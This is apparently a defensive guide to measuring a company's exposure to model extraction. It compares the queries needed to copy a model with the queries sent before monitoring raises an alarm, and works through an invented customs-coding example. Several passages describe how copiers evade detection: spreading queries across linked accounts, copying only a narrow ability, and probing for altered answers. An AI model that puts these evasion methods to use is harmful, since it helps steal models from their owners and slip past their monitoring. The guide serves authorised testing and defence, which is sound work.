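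The reply is a much weaker argument against requiring any test at all. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires a penetration test at least once a year, even though every company's network is different. It also sets a number where one makes sense, such as requiring accounts to lock after at most ten failed logins. A standard for AI services could similarly require companies to try to extract their own models and record the number of queries, the cost and the quality of the copy, without setting a pass mark. The lender would then have had to record 21 queries alongside its limit of 1,000.

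## How to assess exposure to extraction, step by step

A company can test its own models for extraction without waiting for a standard to require it. The assessment compares two numbers. The copy count is how many queries someone needs to build a commercially useful copy, and the alarm count is how many they can send before the company notices. If the copy count is smaller, someone can finish a copy before the company notices.

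### Step 1: List what is worth copying

The security team first lists every model that outsiders can query, including old versions still running. The list may be short. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed models in which outsiders couldn't query most of them, and some of the others allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries.

For each model, the team writes down which ability a copier would want. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people who copy large general models go after mathematical and scientific reasoning, programming and tool use, the interpretation of images and diagrams, and general problem-solving. A specialised model may have only one valuable ability. The entry should be precise enough for a tester to know what to measure, such as "assigns customs codes to clothing" rather than "classifies products".

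Development cost can be a poor guide to a model's value to a copier. A bank's fraud detector may have been cheap to build, but criminals with a faithful copy could test payments on it until they found some that the original would let through. The Forum also warns that a copied general model may lack the original's safety measures. The resulting harm falls mostly on people outside the company, so the team should record it separately from the company's own losses.

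### Step 2: Trace every channel

The same model often reaches customers by several routes, and the company may control only one of them.

| Channel | What a copier can get | Who can see the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own API | Answers, perhaps with probabilities or summaries of reasoning | The company |
| A cloud platform that hosts the model | The same, sometimes with different settings | Mainly the cloud provider |
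| A service that routes queries to many models | The same | The service, which may hide its customers' identities |
| An unauthorised reseller | The same | The reseller, while the company sees only the reseller's accounts |
| A phone or other device | Possibly the weights file itself | Usually nobody |

CNAS sorts the signs of extraction into four kinds: what a customer asks for, who the customer is, where the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. A developer sees nearly all of these on its own API but may see few or none when customers reach the model through a cloud platform. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their inputs or the model's outputs with the developer. Contracts can also leave it unclear which company is responsible for stopping extraction.

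The team should ask each partner who would notice a million extraction queries, and write down that person's name. It should also compare the settings on every route to the model, because removing probabilities from the company's own API achieves little if a partner's version still returns them. If an app contains the weights file, someone may be able to copy the model without sending any queries.

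### Step 3: Name the likely copiers

A test needs a realistic opponent. These rough profiles are a starting point, and the team can adjust them to its own market.

| Copier | Aim | Likely limits |
|---|---|---|
| Small competitor | Sell a cheaper service | Tens of thousands of dollars and a few accounts |
| Large AI developer | Improve a general model | Thousands of accounts and millions of queries |
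| Existing customer | Stop paying for the service | Little extra money, but years of saved answers |
| Fraudster | Find out what the model misses | Few queries, stolen accounts and plenty of time |

Existing customers are easy to overlook because they don't have to do anything unusual to copy a model. A large customer may already have enough answers from normal business to train a copy. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) mentions a customer who copies a model just to avoid paying for it.

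The test should allow about as many queries as the expected copier would make. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) notes that many copiers limit their queries to stay profitable and avoid detection. Allowing unlimited queries would therefore overstate the danger from a small competitor, while a limit of 1,000 would be too low to assess the danger from a large AI developer.

### Step 4: Commission an extraction test

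The testers need written permission that names the accounts, the dates, the maximum number of queries and the person who can stop the test. A cloud partner may have to agree too. If the company built its model on another developer's, that developer's terms may forbid training on the answers, in which case the test needs the developer's consent. A successful test produces a working copy of the model, which the company should guard as carefully as the original and delete afterwards.

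Before the test starts, the product team decides how good a copy would have to be to take customers away. If the team waits for the results, it may be tempted to choose a standard that the surrogate just misses.

Wang and colleagues give a formal version of the copy count, which they call the necessary stealing sample size:

*n*(ε) = the smallest *n* for which the expected value of *ℓ*(surrogate, target) is at most ε

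Here *n* is the number of queries, *ℓ* measures how far the surrogate falls short of the target, and ε is the largest shortfall the copier will accept. The owner and the copier may choose different measures, because the owner may care about every kind of input while the copier cares about only a few. A test that covers every kind of input can then make a model look safer than it is, because copying part of a model tends to take fewer queries. In an experiment that Oliynyk and colleagues cite, surrogates that had to recognise only some of a target's image classes scored higher than those that had to recognise all of them, on the same query budget.

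The testers should have the advantages that a real copier might have. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the copier can collect public data, choose any training method and find out which defence the owner uses, but can't see the target's weights, design or training data. The testers should also start from a good pre-trained model, as a real copier would, and check that their public data doesn't overlap with the target's training data.

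They then build surrogates at several query budgets, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries. If they work from a fixed list of prompts, they can collect answers once for the largest budget and train the surrogates for the smaller budgets on random subsets. If each query depends on earlier answers, they have to start again for each budget. Queries they use to check the surrogate's progress also count towards the budget.

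The team plots accuracy and fidelity against the number of queries. The copy count is the point where the relevant curve crosses the standard that the product team set. The plot should also show three reference points:

- the target's own accuracy, without which the surrogate's accuracy means little;
- the accuracy of the starting model before it sees any of the target's answers;
- the accuracy of the same model after training on public data alone.

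If public data alone produces a model that meets the standard, competitors don't need to copy anything.

Some models need other measures. For a model that returns numbers, such as house prices, fidelity can take the form of *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between surrogate and target) / (sum of squared differences between the target's answers and their average)

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always giving the target's average answer. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) reports this measure for a budget of 500 queries and notes that a fidelity figure can't be interpreted without its query budget. For a fraud or malware detector, the testers should also measure transferability, the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the target.

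An average score can hide how well a copier performs on the task a company sells. When Liu and colleagues compared six copiers, the GAD surrogate had the lowest average accuracy and scored only 35% on a broad test of knowledge, but it had the highest score on primary-school maths, 86%. A company that sells a maths tutor would have ranked its most dangerous copier last if it had looked only at the average.

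### Step 5: Send the same traffic past the monitoring

The testers now send their queries through the live service, or replay them through a copy of the monitoring system. The staff who handle alarms shouldn't know the dates. For each run, the team records how many queries the testers had sent when:

1. the software raised an alarm about extraction;
2. a person looked at it;
3. the company cut off the accounts.

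The alarm count comes from the first line, but the copier keeps collecting answers until the third line. If a copier sends 10,000 queries a day, the alarm goes off after 20,000 queries, and a decision takes two more days, the copier collects 40,000 answers. An automatic email offering a volume discount doesn't count as an alarm.

The same queries can set off very different numbers of alarms depending on how they are sent, so the testers should send them from one account at full speed, from many accounts over several months, and through a partner. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese copiers check the quality of answers to find out whether a provider has altered them. The testers should do the same, especially if the company relies on altered answers as a defence.

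An alarm can also be based on what the queries cover, not just how many there are. Chen and colleagues noticed that extraction queries tend to cover all of a classifier's classes, while ordinary customers ask about fewer. Their system groups the training examples of each class by similarity, treats the middle of each group as the most revealing region, and keeps a running total of how much of these regions the queries have covered. They use the total to decide when to distort the answers, but a company could also keep a total for each customer and raise an alarm when it gets too high.

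The team should run several weeks of ordinary traffic through the same settings and count the false alarms, because almost any system can catch the testers early if it also flags a large share of the company's customers.

### Step 6: Work out what a copy costs

The copy count also gives the copier's bill:

copier's cost = (queries × price per query) + training + staff

cost ratio = copier's cost / cost of independent development

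The list price often overstates what copiers pay, because those who share subscriptions pay less and one with a stolen API key pays nothing. Staff time is easier to underestimate, because it includes failed attempts. Oliynyk and colleagues note that published extraction costs usually leave out the training and the search for a good design, and that estimating the cost of creating a model from scratch is still an open question.

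Companies tend to estimate the cost of independent development from what they spent themselves, but that figure can be badly out of date. If a rival could now reach the same quality with a free open model and some purchased data, the comparison should use that lower cost. It makes sense to report both figures.

Wang and colleagues invert the ratio. Their "attack strength" divides the cost of collecting enough data independently by the cost of collecting it from the target, so copying is cheaper when the result is above 1. The measure excludes training and staff costs. For some models, the strength grows without limit as the copier demands a closer match. For example, a copier can recover a simple linear model completely from a few exact answers, while someone working from noisy real-world data needs more and more of it for each improvement.

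### A worked example

Harbour and all its figures are invented. The company sells a model that reads a description of goods and returns a customs code, with a probability for each likely code. The model cost $4 million to develop, mostly because experts had to assign codes to two million descriptions by hand. Customers pay 1 cent per query.

Before it tests anything, Harbour has a rough idea of how many queries it would take to copy its model. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on text classifiers with no defence, making a copy with similar accuracy took only 5% as many queries as the original had training examples. For Harbour, that would be 100,000 queries.

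The model is right 92% of the time. After talking to customers, the product team decides that they would switch to a cheaper service if it was right at least 88% of the time. The testers get these results:

| Queries | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 61% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 82% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 88% | 91% |
| 300,000 | 89% | 93% |

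The copy count is 100,000. Queries cost $1,000, training $5,000 and staff time $30,000, for a total of $36,000. The cost ratio is $36,000 / $4,000,000, or 0.9%.

If Harbour's monitoring raises an alarm at 300,000 queries, the copier has already collected three times as many answers as it needs. The alarm may help Harbour's lawyers, but it comes too late to protect the model.

If the alarm comes at 20,000 queries and Harbour blocks the account at once, the surrogate is right 80% to 85% of the time, which isn't good enough to sell. But the copier keeps those 20,000 answers and can open another account. With five accounts, it can get all 100,000. An early alarm is therefore enough only if Harbour can recognise the copier when it comes back.

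**Higher prices.** Raising the price to 10 cents per query brings the copier's cost to $45,000, or 1.1% of the development cost. At $1 per query, it is $135,000, or 3.4%. Higher prices make little difference because queries were a small part of the copier's original bill. To make copying cost half as much as development, Harbour would have to charge $19.65 per query, and it would lose its customers long before that.

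**Less informative answers.** Harbour could return only the code, without the probabilities. Suppose a new test shows that a useful copy then takes 300,000 queries. If training and staff costs stay the same, the copier's cost rises to $38,000, so the cost ratio barely changes. But the copier now needs 15 accounts instead of five to get past the early alarm.

The change also makes the service worse, since some customers use the probabilities to decide which shipments an expert should check. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, suggest plotting the quality of customers' answers against the copy's agreement with the original. In one of their simulations, customers got the right label 86% of the time and the copy reached 92% agreement. In another, with a different defence and different queries, the figures were 98% and 90%. The owner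 would much prefer the second result, because customers get more correct labels and the copy matches the original less closely.

**Linked accounts.** Suppose the copier spreads the 100,000 queries over 50 accounts. Each sends only 2,000, so an alarm that counts each account separately never goes off. If Harbour links the accounts and counts them as one, the alarm goes off at 20,000 again. However, it has to find almost all of them. If it misses four, each of those can send 20,000 queries before its own alarm goes off. With the linked group's 20,000, that makes 100,000.

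| Case | Copy count | Alarm count | Copier's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late alarm | 100,000 | 300,000 | $36,000 | 0.9% |
| Early alarm, one account | 100,000 | 20,000 | $36,000 | 0.9% |
| Early alarm, $1 per query | 100,000 | 20,000 | $135,000 | 3.4% |
| Early alarm, no probabilities | 300,000 | 20,000 | $38,000 | 0.95% |
| 50 accounts, not linked | 100,000 | No alarm | $36,000 | 0.9% |
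| 50 accounts, all linked | 100,000 | 20,000 | $36,000 | 0.9% |

The costs assume the copier finishes, even where the alarm would stop the copying. The cost ratio stays below 4% in every row, so Harbour can't deter copying by making it expensive. Its best chance is to notice the copier early and recognise linked accounts.

Two cases still get past the best of these defences. The first is a rival that sells only to clothing importers, so it needs to copy only the clothing codes. If that takes 15,000 queries, the rival can finish from a single account before the early alarm goes off. The second is a customs broker that sends Harbour 2,000 genuine descriptions a week and will have 100,000 answers after 50 weeks. Harbour can't treat that as suspicious, since the broker is one of its best customers. For customers like this, Harbour has to rely mainly on the contract.

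### Step 7: Record the result and decide who acts

The record should let someone who wasn't there understand the decision. It should state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company's defences. Harbour's might look like this:

| Entry | Harbour's record |
|---|---|
| Valuable ability | Customs codes, especially for clothing |
| Copy count | 100,000 for all goods; 15,000 for clothing |
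| Alarm count | 20,000 from one account; no alarm from 50 unlinked accounts |
| Cost ratio | 0.9% of Harbour's own cost; 9% of a rival's cheapest alternative, at $400,000 |
| Residual risk | High until the company links accounts; still high for clothing afterwards |
| Decision | Start linking accounts; test the service without probabilities |
| Owner | Head of product |
| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner after a relevant change |

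A relevant change could be a new model version, a new sales channel, an extra field in the answers or the publication of a better attack. The record should also list the extraction methods the testers used, so the next team can try others.

A company can use the copy count to set a threshold for starting an investigation, in addition to the warning signs that the American agencies recommend, such as usage that doesn't fit the subscription. Harbour might investigate any group of linked accounts that sends 10,000 queries in 90 days, a tenth of what a full copy takes. It should first check how many honest customers send that many. If most of them do, the rule needs another condition, such as accounts less than three months old or queries that cover an unusually wide range of goods.

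**Which logs to keep.** CNAS's four kinds of signal make a good checklist. The company should also record which model version answered and whether it returned probabilities, because investigators may later need to estimate what a copier obtained. Fifty accounts that each send 20 queries a day take 100 days to collect 100,000 answers, so 30 days of logs would cover less than a third of the campaign. To protect customers' privacy, a company can delete the text of queries sooner than the account and payment records.

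Getting around a ban could break American computer-misuse law, as Sokhansanj argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), so the company should keep a copy of each ban notice it sends and any evidence that the same people returned. Records of tests and fixes may also help to show that it took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, but a record of a serious weakness that nobody fixed could undermine that claim.

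**Who decides.** CNAS observes that security, trust and safety, and commercial teams at cloud providers often each hold part of the evidence, so nobody sees the whole picture. A workable division is:

- The security team runs the tests and the monitoring, and can slow down a suspicious account immediately without asking anyone.
- The fraud team leads the investigation, because it knows how to work with payment and identity records.
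- The legal team approves notices to customers, preserves evidence and decides whether the company has to report an incident.
- The product team owns the risk, since it decides what the answers contain and loses the revenue if a copy succeeds.

These teams will disagree. The fraud team may want to ban an account that brings in $200,000 a year, and the product team may want to wait. The company should name one person in advance who can settle such disputes within a day, because the copier keeps collecting answers while the teams argue.

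### What a test can't rule out

The test may make the company look safer than it is, because a real copier may be better than the testers. It may find a method that needs fewer queries, which would make the true copy count lower than the measured one. It may also disguise its traffic better, which would make the true alarm count higher.

If the testers build a useful copy before the alarm, they have proved that it can be done, but an alarm that comes first shows only that these testers failed with these methods. Two of the detectors that Liu and colleagues tried recognised one copier's traffic but largely missed another's, so a company whose testers used only the first copier's method would get a falsely reassuring report. It is safer to use several methods, keep the lowest copy count and the highest alarm count, and require a wide margin between them. An alarm at a tenth of the copy count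 leaves room for a copier several times better than the testers, while one at nine-tenths leaves almost no room.

If training on extra answers makes a surrogate worse, as it sometimes did in the same study, the testers should adjust their training settings and try again before they report that more queries don't help.

The likely loss is even harder to estimate, because a company usually can't see what a copier did with its answers, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. Suppose Harbour thinks a successful copy would cost it between $100,000 and $600,000 a year, and linking accounts would cost $60,000 a year. Linking accounts would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a successful copy by 10 percentage points at the high estimate, or by 60 points at the low one. Harbour's managers may not know the true chance, but they can discuss whether either reduction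 is believable.

### When to accept the risk

A company can reasonably accept the risk when a copy would give a rival little advantage, for example because a free open model does the job just as well, or because the company replaces its model so often that a copy would soon be out of date. It can also accept the risk when every available defence would cost more than the likely loss.

A firm that resells another company's model without changing it doesn't need to commission an extraction test. The valuable abilities belong to the supplier, the firm can't change the model or see all of its traffic, and the supplier's terms might forbid such a test. But the firm still has to protect its API keys and watch for customers who resell access, because it may have to pay their bills and the supplier may cut it off.

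Firms that only use a vendor's model can ask how well the vendor protects it. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, says utilities can reasonably ask AI vendors how they detect and respond to account abuse and data extraction. A useful answer would include measured copy and alarm counts, though few vendors are likely to give them.

A reseller that has trained the supplier's model further on its own data, or written a long system prompt for it, has something of its own to lose and should assess that part separately. If it has added only a short prompt that a competitor could write in an afternoon, it can record the risk as accepted and set a date to review it.
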